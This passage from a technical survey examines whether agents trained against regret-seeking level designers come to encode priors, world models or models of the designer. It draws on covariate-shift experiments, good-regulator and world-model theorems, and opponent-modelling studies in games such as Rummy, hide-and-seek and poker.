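4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until some designer has used every level.

The result is a *Bayesian level-perfect minimax-regret policy*. Each round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and cannot raise the worst regret on the rest. With the mixture of closed and glass doors, the designer uses only the closed doors in the first round. In later rounds, the policy learns to open the glass door with the prize behind it, which removes its regret there.

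The fixed behaviour can limit later improvement. If a new level begins exactly like an old one, the policy must begin it the same way, even if something else would be better there. The guarantee in each round therefore holds only relative to policies that obey the same restriction.

Beukman and colleagues prove that such a policy acts consistently with a *perfect Bayesian* policy after every history it can reach. A perfect Bayesian policy acts optimally for some belief about which level it is on, and it updates that belief by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. For a history that can arise in the first game, the belief starts from the first designer's mix of levels. If some other policy did better from that point on, the agent could switch to it after that history and lower its average regret on the mix, which is impossible at equilibrium. The same argument covers each of the other reachable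 histories, using the earliest designer whose levels could produce it.

This result is the closest thing to a formal proof of the encoding claim, but it uses a sequence of designers instead of one. The belief at the closed doors comes from the first designer, and the belief at the glass doors comes from a later one, for whom almost any mix would work. The theorem also constrains only the policy's actions. At the closed doors, the belief makes both doors equally good, so it still doesn't explain the policy's odds of choosing each one.

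The proof also covers histories that the policy never reaches, though it may have to replace the policy's behaviour there with something better. It then uses a standard result of game theory, that a strategy is optimal for some belief unless some alternative is strictly better in every case. This condition is very easy to meet, which is one reason to be careful about inferring real beliefs from optimal behaviour.

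Another example from the same paper shows the difference between holding a prior and continually expecting the worst. There are two levels, A and B. The agent first lands in one of two rooms, and the room matches the level 99% of the time. It then bets $100 on which level it is on. Betting on the level that matches the room earns $98 on average, while someone who knew the level would earn $100, so the regret is $2 on both levels. If the agent instead guards against the worst level again once it is in the room, it bets by coin flip, because either level is still possible. It then earns nothing on average and has a regret of $100.

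The minimax-regret policy for the whole game bets on the room. An agent that started with even odds on the two levels and updated them by Bayes' rule would make the same bets. An agent that ignored what it had seen and imagined a worst-case designer at every step would do fifty times worse. So a minimax-regret policy can't encode a suspicion of the designer that evidence never reduces.

### When the designer changes the frequencies

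Jiang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about how a designer's frequencies affect a policy. They study cases in which a feature of the environment, such as whether roads are icy, has a true distribution and the designer trains the agent on a different one. They call this mismatch *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. The mismatch does harm when, after some history, the best policy under the designer's frequencies differs from the best policy under the true ones. As the previous section showed, that can happen only while the history leaves the level uncertain, so a driver who can see the ice doesn't need to know how often roads are icy.

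In the main fruit experiment, the apple is right 70% of the time, so always eating the banana earns 3.0 on average and always eating the apple earns 2.1. The agent also has to learn to kick down the locked doors between the rooms to reach the fruit. Each method trained for 200 million steps in ten separate runs.

Agents trained on random levels plateaued at a return of about 1.0. They had trained with the correct fruit drawn at its true rate, but random levels made it hard to learn to get through the rooms. Agents trained with regret-based replay did worse because their preferred fruit kept changing. The researchers then let replay choose the rooms but drew the correct fruit at its true rate. These agents learned to cross more rooms, and they chose the banana whenever they reached the end. When the researchers made the apple correct less often, further below the switching point of 10/13,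 plain replay's disadvantage shrank, because the designer then had to shift the frequencies further to change which fruit was the better choice.

The second experiment is a car-racing task with black ice that the driver cannot see. Accelerating and braking have no effect on an icy piece of track. The true chance that a piece is icy varies from track to track and averages about 6%. Agents trained for five million steps and then drove on longer, more complicated tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The table gives their average returns.

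| Chance of ice | Random levels | Plain replay | Replay, ice drawn at true rate | Replay, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

On the true distribution, plain replay scored 543 (standard error 21) and the corrected method, described below, scored 616 (standard error 6), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between plain replay and random levels is less certain, since random levels had a standard error of 23. Replay also updates the network half as often for the same amount of driving. This affects all three replay methods equally, so the fairest comparison is between plain replay and replay with ice drawn at its true rate.

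Jiang and colleagues introduced the problem with a designer that shows a driver too much ice, so the driver learns to drive too cautiously in good weather. The experiment produced the opposite shift, and the agent saw less ice under plain replay than on random levels. The researchers suggest that ice-free tracks allow higher returns, which leaves more room for regret.

If the driver learned to expect any particular amount of ice, it therefore expected too little. A policy that imagined a hostile designer would have expected more. Any bias came from the levels this designer actually sampled using imperfect estimates of regret, and an ideal regret-maximising designer might have chosen different ones. An argument about what policies learn from real training therefore has to be based on the levels the actual designer chose, rather than those a worst-case designer would choose.

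The experiment is weaker evidence about beliefs. The researchers measured returns and exposure to ice, and did not look for an expectation inside the network. The driver has no memory from one image to the next, so unlike an exact Bayesian, it can't count the ice it has met. Training frequencies can still affect such a policy, for example through a habitual speed, but the first premise concerns policies with memory. The fruit-eating agent has a memory, but nothing it sees before eating indicates which fruit is right, so it has no evidence for updating a prior.

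### Training on the designer's levels without its frequencies

Drawing the ice at its true rate removes the bias, but it also stops the designer from giving the agent extra practice on ice. The corrected method avoids this by changing what the agent learns from each step. It works as follows in the driving task:

1. The designer picks a track, icy or not, and the agent drives on it.
2. At each step, the program copies the car's exact position and motion into a second simulator.
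3. The program redraws the ice on the part of the copied track that the car has not yet reached. It uses the true distribution, updated by Bayes' rule on the ice met so far.
4. The program applies the agent's action in the copy, and the agent learns from the reward and next state that result. Jiang and colleagues call this a *fictitious transition*.

Suppose the designer has picked a very icy track. Before the start, the expected chance of ice on each piece is about 6%. If four of the first ten pieces are icy, the expected chance for each remaining piece rises to 5/26, or about 19%. The agent gets plenty of practice at situations that arise on icy tracks, but it learns to expect ice only as often as ice would follow the same drive in real use.

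Agents trained with this method met more ice than agents trained on random levels. They did as well as any others on the true distribution and had the best average score at every higher rate of ice. At 40% ice, for instance, they scored 195, against 75 for replay with ice drawn at its true rate.

The correction requires knowledge of the true distribution and a simulator that the program can reset to any state. The experiment used an exact copy of the simulator, but a practical system might have to learn one. The analysis also assumes that the designer gives some probability to every level that can really occur. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-seeking designer may put all its probability on a few levels with irreducible regret.

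An agent can therefore become robust by practising on a designer's difficult levels while learning the true odds instead of the designer's frequencies. This does not refute the encoding argument for policies that strictly minimise the largest regret, because the corrected method has a slightly different objective. In the fruit task, the corrected method leads to always eating the banana, which has a largest regret of 3. The minimax-regret policy has a largest regret of about 2.31, but when the apple is right 70% of the time it earns only 2.79 on average, compared with 3.0 for always eating the banana.

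Jiang and colleagues also describe the designer as a fellow player and compare their method to off-belief learning, a technique for training agents that cooperate. Such agents can invent private codes, using otherwise pointless actions to signal information to a partner. Off-belief learning prevents this by training each agent as if its partners' past actions had followed a fixed, known rule. Similarly, fictitious transitions are used to train the policy as if the designer had drawn the level from the true distribution.

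Unlike a partner, the designer makes all its choices before the episode starts, so it cannot react to the policy's actions or send further signals. During the episode, the only fact about the designer that matters to an action's value is how likely it was to choose each level. A policy that knew those probabilities would gain nothing from also knowing that the designer was looking for its weaknesses. The argument could therefore show at most that the policy learns a prior over levels, which is not a model of the designer.

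### Caution learned from altered data

A policy might still seem to expect an opponent if it avoided gambles that were fair on average. Grau-Moya and colleagues show how to produce such caution by changing the training data alone. Their agents choose between urns of ten marbles, where a green marble pays 1, a red one costs 1 and a white one pays nothing. During training, the program changes the odds of each outcome $o$ according to the agent's own estimate $V(o)$ of its value:

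$$\rho(o\mid a)\;\propto\;T(o\mid a)\,e^{\beta V(o)}.$$

Here $T$ gives the ordinary odds after action $a$. If $\beta$ is negative, outcomes that the agent values come up less often than under $T$. With $\beta=-0.2$, an urn of five green and five red marbles yields green only 40% of the time, and its average payoff falls from 0 to about −0.2. For small $\beta$, the agent in effect values each option at its ordinary average plus $\beta$ times the variance, so it learns to avoid variable payoffs. Agents trained with $\beta=-1$ mostly chose an urn of white marbles over a mixed one.

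This training resembles play against a designer because the odds respond to the agent's expectations. But to act as it does, the agent only has to learn that mixed urns pay less than their contents suggest, and it would learn the same from a machine with those odds built in.

Aversion to *ambiguity*, or unknown odds, is harder to explain with a prior. Suppose one urn has five green and five red marbles, and another has green and red in unknown proportions. Someone who prefers the first urn when green wins might expect the second to have more red than green. That person should then prefer the second urn when red wins. In the experiments the economist Daniel Ellsberg described, people stay with the known urn. No single prior over the contents can account for both choices, but a person who judges each urn by the worst of several priors would make them.

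If minimax-regret training produced this sort of caution, there would be no single prior to equate with the designer's mix. Grau-Moya and colleagues induce the caution in two stages. They first train several networks separately on green, red and white marbles. The networks' value estimates come to match for these colours but differ for colours they weren't trained on. A further policy then learns to choose between urns using only the average of the networks' value estimates for each urn and how much those estimates differ, without seeing the marbles. Its training includes blue marbles, which are new to the networks.

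When blue marbles reduced the agent's reward, the policy learned to avoid urns that the networks disagreed about. It then also avoided urns with yellow marbles, which no part of the system had been trained on. This training involved no opponent, and the policy had learned only that disagreement was associated with lower reward. When blue marbles instead gave high reward, the same procedure produced a policy that favoured the unfamiliar urns.

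## What theorems say a robust agent must represent

The evidence so far concerns what training tends to produce. Several theorems show something stronger, that any policy with low regret must have a certain internal model, however the policy came about. None of them is specifically about minimax-regret training, so applying them to it takes some reconstruction.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that responds to a system to keep outcomes steady. When the system is in state $s$ and the regulator makes response $r$, the outcome is $z=\psi(r,s)$. The best regulators are those whose outcomes vary least, as measured by entropy.

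Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to a state in a way that leads to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes in a way that leads to $z_2$. It could make its outcomes less varied by always choosing the response there that leads to whichever of the two is more common overall, so it is not among the best. All of a best regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. The simplest such regulator makes only one response to each state, so its response is a function of the state, $r=h(s)$. Conant and Ashby count any regulator of this kind as a model of the system.

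Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that this function can be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing in every state would count as a model of a system it ignores. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the state, so a regulator that copies its input also qualifies. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) mentions similar criticism of the theorem's loose definitions. A policy that opens whichever glass door has the prize behind it would also count as a model in this sense, although it needs no record of where prizes usually are.

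*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a more careful version, in which any good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in a roughly Bayesian way. The theorem permits this interpretation but does not require it, so the beliefs are much like the as-if adversaries of regularised policies.

Wentworth also gives conditions under which the regulator must have an internal model. The regulator receives information in two parts and has to remember the first until it acts, storing as little as possible while still being able to choose the best action every time. The second part sets the regulator's task, and the tasks must be varied enough that any two different posteriors (updated beliefs) about the system call for different actions in at least one task. The memory then has exactly one state for each posterior. For the coins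 in the previous section, a tally of heads and tails would meet this condition, and the same tally would work for many different priors, so even this stronger theorem does not show that the memory contains the prior.

### Causal models from announced shifts

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study agents that cope with known changes to their environment. A *causal model* records which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it also predicts what happens when someone changes a variable from outside. The changes in question are *local*, which means that they alter a variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing it at one value. The theorem has four main assumptions:

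- The agent's decision affects its own payoff but not the environment.
- The best policy depends on how likely the various states of the environment are.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- After every local change, and every random mixture of such changes, the agent's average payoff is within $\delta$ of the best possible with the same observations.

If $\delta$ is zero, the agent's choices determine the whole causal model for every variable that influences the payoff, apart from rare, finely balanced cases. If $\delta$ is small, they determine it approximately, with an error proportional to $\delta$. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a policy with low regret.

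The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. The two closed doors give a simple example, with a prize worth 3 on the left and 1 on the right. Let $p$ be the usual chance that the prize is on the left, which the agent has learned and an investigator wants to find out. The investigator announces that, with probability $\lambda$, someone will put the prize on the left wherever it was before. The chance of finding it there is now $\lambda+(1-\lambda)p$, and the agent should switch from the right door to the left when this chance passes 1/4. If the agent switches at $\lambda=0.1$, then $p$ must be 1/6, because $0.1+0.9\times\tfrac16=\tfrac14$. (If $p$ is above 1/4 to begin with, the investigator can announce moves to the right instead.)

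This agent must store a prior in some form, because its choices depend on $p$ and would otherwise be wrong for some value of $\lambda$. If $p$ were a designer's mix, the agent would have to encode that mix. But a minimax-regret policy is not told which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt note that their theorem also covers agents without this information, provided that their regret is low after every change. With closed doors, no such agent exists, because every policy has a regret of at least 3/4 on one of the two levels. With glass doors, a single policy has zero regret after every change, but the best policy no longer depends on how likely each state is, which violates the second assumption. The theorem therefore applies to neither case.

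### Transition models from multi-step goals

Richens and colleagues replace the announced changes with a large set of goals. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the current state, the rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

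The theorem says that the policy of such an agent determines the environment's *transition probabilities*, the chances that each action leads from one state to another. If the true probability is $P$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

On the ice, the mouse from the second section moves the way it intends 75% of the time. If it achieves 90% of the best success rate on all goals of depth up to 101, an investigator can estimate that 75% to within about 6.5 percentage points from the mouse's choices alone.

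To do so, the investigator sets either-or goals. The mouse must try the same step 100 times, returning to the same place before each attempt. Its first action commits it either to the goal of at most $r$ successes or to the goal of more than $r$. A mouse that chooses well commits to the more likely result, so as $r$ rises from 0 to 100, its choice switches near the median number of successes, about 75. A less capable mouse may switch somewhat early or late, which is why the error depends on $\delta$.

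The theorem does not apply to an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues construct an optimal agent of this kind whose policy is compatible with any transition probabilities. The theorem also gives no useful bound for goals of depth one, such as reaching the goal square of a maze. It therefore does not cover most of the maze-running agents in the earlier experiments, although it might cover an agent trained to carry out long sequences of instructions.

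Richens and colleagues caution that their result shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In their experiments, they recovered the transition probabilities of a random 20-state environment with low average error, even though the agent failed completely on some goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that randomise, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The theorem can also hold when the agent cannot tell states apart, but only if the goals refer to the true states. The agent could then achieve a goal without knowing that it had, but it would still need the right probabilities to decide which goal to attempt. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may need no model of the hidden states. For example, an agent that always sees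 the same thing gains nothing from knowing how the hidden states change.

### Belief-like memory from average regret

The theorems above require good performance on every goal or after every change. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires it only on average, and allows randomised policies and hidden states. The tasks are bets. After some history, the agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a given sequence of actions. If the event has probability $p$, let $m=|p-\tfrac12|$ be the margin by which one side of the bet is better, and let $w$ be the chance that the agent takes the wrong side. The agent's regret, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is

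$$w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If an event has an 80% chance and an agent takes the wrong side a fraction $w$ of the time, its regret is $0.75w$. An agent with a regret of 0.03 therefore takes the wrong side only 4% of the time.

The same formula shows when memory is necessary. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has an 80% chance after one and a 20% chance after the other. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, it must bet on the event with the same probability each time. Its chances of betting on the less likely outcome then add up to 1, and its average regret on the pair is at least 0.375. An agent with low average regret can therefore confuse such histories only rarely.

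A bet at even odds shows only whether someone's probability for an event is above or below one half. Two people who put the chance that the apple is right at 10/13 and 6/10 would both bet on the apple. To recover the number, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and varies the odds. If the lottery had a 70% chance of winning, the first person would bet on the apple and the second would choose the lottery.

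This is the closest any of the theorems comes to requiring a stored prior for the designer's mix. Nayebi's framework lets the hidden level be part of the starting state, so the probabilities the agent must get right can include each level's frequency. An agent that did well on enough lotteries about the fruit would have to encode the 10/13 somewhere. But ordinary training does not include these lotteries, and eating the fruit cannot replace them, because at 10/13 both fruits are equally good. As Nayebi says, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

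### Memory without a label

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting closest to a maze-runner's. Its agent knows its goal but has to work out from experience which environment it is in. Each environment can stand for a level. The theorem concerns two levels that share a state, such as a junction, where the good actions on one level are bad on the other. The agent chooses its action based on its memory and goal, and its return on each level falls short of the best possible by at most a fixed amount.

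The conclusion uses *total variation*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Yamin and colleagues compare the distributions of the agent's memory on its arrival at the shared state, one for each level, and prove that

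$$\mathrm{TV}\ge1-\eta-\eta',\qquad \eta=\frac{\text{shortfall}}{\text{chance of arrival}\times\text{discount}\times\text{value gap}}.$$

$\eta$ applies to one level and $\eta'$ to the other. The discount is the weight rewards have by the time of arrival, and the value gap is how much better the good actions are than the rest.

Suppose the agent is certain to reach the junction on both levels, the discount there is 0.9, the value gap is 1 and the shortfall is 0.1. Each wrong turn reduces the return by 0.9, so the agent can turn the wrong way at most $0.1/0.9\approx0.11$ of the time. It must turn left at least 89% of the time on one level and at most 11% of the time on the other. Since it chooses its turn from its memory, the memory distributions on the two levels must differ by at least $1-2(0.1/0.9)$, or about 0.78. Someone who saw only the agent's memory, and knew that the two levels were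 equally common, could name the level correctly about 89% of the time.

Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm to reach, but in half the cases the controls for up and down are swapped, and nothing in the corridor reveals this. They trained each kind of network eight times. A network without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, which is worse than the 50% it would get by committing to either arm. Networks with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time, and a memoryless network with access to the true control setting always succeeded.

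The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from a network's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When the agent first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance for any network. After the agent stepped into an arm and came back, accuracy rose to 97–100% for networks with memory and stayed at 50% for the one without. The result at the first arrival is consistent with the theorem, because a wrong first step wastes only the time it takes to turn round, so the value gap there is small.

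According to a second theorem, one can also approximately reconstruct the local transition probabilities from such a memory if it is good enough to predict the agent's prospects on a range of simple test goals that each depend on a single next step. In ForkWorld, the researchers trained another network to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its memory and its action. For one of the networks with memory, the predictions were wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common next position.

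### What follows for minimax-regret policies

The theorem of Yamin and colleagues applies most directly to minimax-regret training, because their shortfall is the same quantity as regret on a level. A policy with low regret on every level must remember anything it has learned that distinguishes levels requiring different actions. For example, a maze-runner that has found one arm of a junction empty must still remember this when it returns, because the junction looks the same as before. With a rich enough set of goals, its memory or its policy must also encode how the maze responds to its actions.

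Irreducible regret can cancel the requirement to remember. Suppose that on some levels the agent glimpses the prize before the doors close, and on others it sees nothing. As with the mixture of closed and glass doors, a minimax-regret policy may then have a regret of 3/4 on every level, and with value gaps of 3 and 1 the bound becomes

$$1-\frac{3/4}{3}-\frac{3/4}{1}=0.$$

So the theorem does not require the policy to remember the glimpse. A policy that ignores the glimpse and opens the left door three times in four is still a minimax-regret policy.

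On levels that look identical throughout, the agent's memory has the same distribution until it acts, so the total variation is zero. The theorem then gives a lower limit on regret instead of a requirement on memory. If the value gaps are $a$ and $b$, arrival is certain and there is no discounting, the shortfall $\varepsilon$ must satisfy

$$1-\frac{\varepsilon}{a}-\frac{\varepsilon}{b}\le0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\varepsilon\ge\frac{ab}{a+b}.$$

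(Yamin and colleagues use the same gap for both levels, but their proof also works with two different gaps.) This is the irreducible regret calculated earlier, which is 1 for the T-mazes and 30/13 for the apple and the banana. Near-optimal play on both levels is impossible here, so theorems that assume it cannot show what the policy must represent, even though the designer's frequencies could matter most on these levels.

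The theorem about transition models also leaves out the designer's mix, for a different reason. It assumes the agent can reach any state from any other, but an agent in one T-maze can never reach the other T-maze during the episode. The designer chooses between them before the first transition, so the probabilities of that choice are not among the transition probabilities the policy must encode.

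None of these theorems implies that a policy must model the designer. Suppose two designers, a trained network and a search with a list of saved levels, draw on the same set of levels, and some policy has low regret on every level in the set. The policy meets the theorems' performance assumptions whichever designer trained it, so the theorems imply the same things about it in both cases. For Nayebi's results, which concern averages, this argument also requires the two designers to use each level equally often. The earlier argument from interchangeable designers covered only the equilibrium guarantee, and this one extends it to the theorems here. A policy may still represent more than the theorems require.

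### When the designer is part of what the agent must learn

The definition in Dennis and colleagues lets designers keep changing the environment after an episode begins. Once another agent acts in the environment, the best action depends on that agent's policy. *Position* (2024), a paper on tests of social reasoning in language models, points out that agents in such settings therefore commonly learn a model of the other agents' policies.

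Imagine that the agent opens the doors over and over, and sees each time where the prize was. Between attempts, the designer hides the prize again, and 80% of the time it picks the door that the agent did not just open. The designer's habit is now one of the environment's transition probabilities. The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires the policy to encode it, approximately, under these conditions:

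1. The designer follows a fixed rule, and its choices depend only on the current state and the agent's action.
2. The agent sees the whole state, including anything the designer responds to.
3. No move by the designer permanently cuts the agent off from any state.
4. The agent has multi-step goals whose success depends on the designer's moves, and does nearly as well on them as possible.

A designer that is still learning breaks the first condition, and one that keeps a hidden record of the agent's weaknesses breaks the second. Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem requires the policy to encode what the designer does, but not its reasons for doing it. A spring-loaded machine that moved the prize to the other door 80% of the time would impose the same requirement.

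Several designers may also take turns. Suppose that one of them paints the corridor red and hides the prize on the left 80% of the time, while the other paints it blue and hides the prize on the left 20% of the time. By the time the agent reaches the doors, it can no longer see the paint. A corollary in Nayebi's paper covers this case, with each designer as a "regime". For an agent that makes even bets on where the prize is with an average regret of 0.03, a pair of histories from different designers can leave the memory in the same state at most 8% of the time. The requirement to track the designer holds exactly when:

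1. The same observation can occur under both designers.
2. Opposite choices are clearly better under the two, and such cases come up often enough to affect the average.
3. The agent's regret is low on the same mixture of cases, in comparison with the best choice given its history.

The third condition can hold only if earlier observations reveal which designer made the environment. If both corridors were grey, the best choice given the agent's history would be the same under both designers, so the agent would have nothing to track. When all three conditions hold, the agent could meet the requirement by remembering the paint colour and which door goes with it. It would not have to tell the two designers apart if they had the same habits.

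Minimax-regret training usually fails the third condition, because it measures regret against a policy that knows where the prize is, not against the best reply to each designer's habits. If the prize can be behind either door whatever the colour of the corridor, the minimax-regret policy ignores the colour and opens the left door three times in four. A policy that relied on the colour would have larger regret on the rare levels where the colour pointed to the wrong door, and a regret-seeking designer would choose those levels more often. For the designer's identity to matter, training would have to treat each designer as a level and measure regret against the best policy for that designer.

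An agent model needs even stronger conditions, which Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests. The designer's aim would have to be a variable in the causal model that influences where the prize goes. Someone would have to change that aim and tell the agent about each change, as in the earlier test for an agent model. If the agent then had low regret after every change without further training, it would have to encode how the prize's location depends on the designer's aim. The original theorem also requires that the agent's decision not affect the designer's choice, though Yamin and colleagues note that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the result to sequential decisions that do affect the environment. The maze-running networks never receive information about the designer's aim, so their training does not meet these conditions.

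## When reasoning about the designer pays

The theorems in the previous section set a lower limit on what a capable policy must represent. Whether a policy would gain by representing more depends on the setting. In ordinary maze training a stored prior can already help, because the frequencies of levels matter wherever several levels look the same. A policy that also represents how or why the designer chooses levels can profit from this if the designer acts during the episode, if the policy's memory lasts from one episode to the next, or if the policy knew something about designers before the training began. (This list is a reconstruction from the cases below.)

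### Three conditions

Suppose a designer pushes a robot while it learns to walk. A long stride covers two metres, or nothing if a push lands during it. A short stride covers one metre either way. If the designer pushes at random on a quarter of all steps, long strides average 1.5 metres and are the better choice. If the designer instead watches the robot and pushes on three-quarters of long strides and no short ones, long strides average half a metre, so the robot should take short ones. But a robot that takes only short strides is never pushed, and if it stored only the frequency of pushes, it would treat long strides as safe. It does better if it represents how the pushes depend on its own behaviour.

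The designer in the published PAIRED robot experiments applies forces throughout an episode, but this does not create this situation because the designer cannot respond to anything the robot does. Its whole sequence of forces is in effect one level. The designer in the earlier, unsuccessful attempt seemed to tell the two robots apart. Against that designer, a protagonist could in principle have gained by moving like the antagonist.

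Memory across episodes matters for a different reason. Take the designer from the previous section that hides the prize, 80% of the time, behind the door the agent did not just open. The prize is worth 3 on the left and 1 on the right. An agent that remembers its last choice can switch doors every time. It finds the prize on 80% of attempts and earns 1.6 per attempt on average. If the program clears the agent's memory after each attempt, the agent can only open the left door with some fixed probability $p$, which earns

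$$0.2+2.8p-2.4p^2.$$

Without memory, the agent can earn at most about 1.02, at $p=7/12$, because it could not act on the designer's habit even if it knew that habit perfectly. The minimax-regret policy for a single attempt, with $p=3/4$, earns 0.95.

An agent with knowledge from elsewhere can benefit from reasoning about the designer even when the designer does not react and the agent has no memory of earlier attempts. Suppose a language model plays a single round and is told in its instructions that the developers kept only the rooms in which the previous version of the model failed. If the model also has the information that the previous version always opened the left door, it can conclude that the prize is on the right, because it has learned from text what it means to build a test out of past failures.

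The usual maze training meets none of these conditions. The program fixes the level before the episode starts, so the agent can't change it, and clears the agent's memory when the episode ends. The network starts from random weights, and its observations contain no information about how anyone makes mazes. Training does adjust the weights across episodes as the designer changes, so the training process as a whole responds to the designer. But during an episode, the policy has no memory of earlier levels to compare with the current one, and the designer makes no further choices for it to prepare for.

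### Opponents in games

Most of the evidence on when modelling an opponent helps comes from programs trained to play games. The simplest thing to infer about an opponent is which cards it holds. Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, trained a network to play two-player Indian Rummy, in which each player draws and discards until one can arrange all 13 cards into runs and sets. A player may take the card the other has just discarded, but this reveals that the player wanted it. The network first copied games played by a strong search program, then trained against two weaker programs. It then won 54% of its games against the strong program, which explicitly tracks its opponent's draws and discards.

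Mohan then fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to predict the opponent's hidden hand. The 13 cards that the probe rated most likely included 47.2% of the hand on average. The figure was 37.3% for card counting, which treats every card not known to be elsewhere as equally likely, and 25% for random guessing.

The comparison somewhat favors the probe because the card-counting baseline gives no extra weight to cards that the opponent picked up in full view. Such a card must be in the opponent's hand unless it has been discarded, and the network receives a record of these pickups as input. Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from information that the network merely passed along. The rest is inference about hidden cards, which play the same role here as the unseen areas of a maze. The probe's lead is not evidence that the network represents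 the opponent's goals, or that the policy uses the information the probe found.

An opponent's destination is closer to a purpose. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) had two agents compete for food on an 11 by 11 grid, where each agent saw only the cells near it. They compared an ordinary learner with one that had an extra network to predict where the opponent was heading. Both trained against an opponent that goes for the nearest food it believes is available. The table shows how much more food the learner with the predictor collected on a map with seven items, in the settings where the ordinary learner also trained well.

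| Opponent | Agents see 2 cells away | Agents see 5 cells away |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-food forager (used in training) | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Random-food forager (new to the learner) | +0.31 | +0.52 |
| Tracker (new to the learner) | +0.12 | +0.02 |

The tracker sees the whole grid and races to whatever food is nearest the learner. Petran and Edelkamp say the gain against it is small because its target depends on where the learner is, which the learner can already observe. Predicting a forager's target adds information, because that target is a fact about the environment that the learner cannot see.

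A regret-seeking designer resembles the tracker because both base their choices on the learner. This gives some support to the view that a model of such a designer would be redundant. But the analogy is imperfect, because the learner receives its position as an input but not its weaknesses. A policy that could discover its weaknesses might still gain by expecting levels that exploit them.

The learner did use its predictions. When the researchers blanked them out at test time, it went from 0.64 ahead of the ordinary learner to 0.47 behind, although a blank prediction is also an unfamiliar input, which could hurt by itself. In settings where the ordinary learner trained badly, the learner with the predictor was ahead even of the tracker's other victims, by 0.52 to 1.13 items, and it kept most of that lead when its predictions were blanked out. In those settings, the predictor had mainly made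 training steadier. Each setting had only three training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Good results against an opponent do not show that a player has a model of it. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, demonstrate this with a repeated game of hide-and-seek. Both players choose one of two places at the same moment. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. If the opponent chooses the first place with probability $q$, a player who knows $q$ can earn an average of

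$$|2q-1|$$

per round, while a player who flips a coin earns zero on average against anyone. With $q=0.6$, the knowledge is worth 10 points over a match of 50 rounds. With $q=0.5$, which is the equilibrium, it is worth nothing, just as the equilibrium policy in the fruit task had nothing to gain from knowing the designer's mix.

The formula also shows why scores are poor evidence that a player models its opponent. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same choice, so a player's score can improve while its forecasts remain bad. Xie and colleagues found something like this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. It played against programs that keep explicit estimates of the other player, so the correct forecasts were available for comparison. Fine-tuning on good moves raised its average score per match by 15.8 points when it was the seeker, to 2.3, and by 13.2 points when it was the hider,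 to −1.2. A version that also learned to write out a prediction before moving improved in both roles too. But on six recorded matches, that version's probabilities for the opponent's next move had a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering one half. Six matches is a small sample, and the test format differed from live play.

Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that OpenAI has since superseded. It made the better choice on 66.7% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and on 96.3% when the researchers supplied the correct estimate. On a larger set of matches, the model's own estimates were less accurate than giving the same answer every time. If this pattern extends to designers, a language model would benefit more readily from a description of its designer than from encountering the designer's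 levels one after another.

Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, varied memory in poker games between three copies of Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. They ran five sessions of 100 hands in each of four conditions: players had written notes that they could keep between hands, advice on poker strategy, both, or neither. Players with notes began by labelling their opponents as aggressive or cautious, then wrote predictions for particular situations, and in some cases recorded what an opponent seemed to think of them. Raters found no opponent models among players without notes. Bluffs that relied on a specific opponent's tendency to fold occurred in 18.2% of hands with notes and advice, in 11.6% with notes alone, and never without notes.

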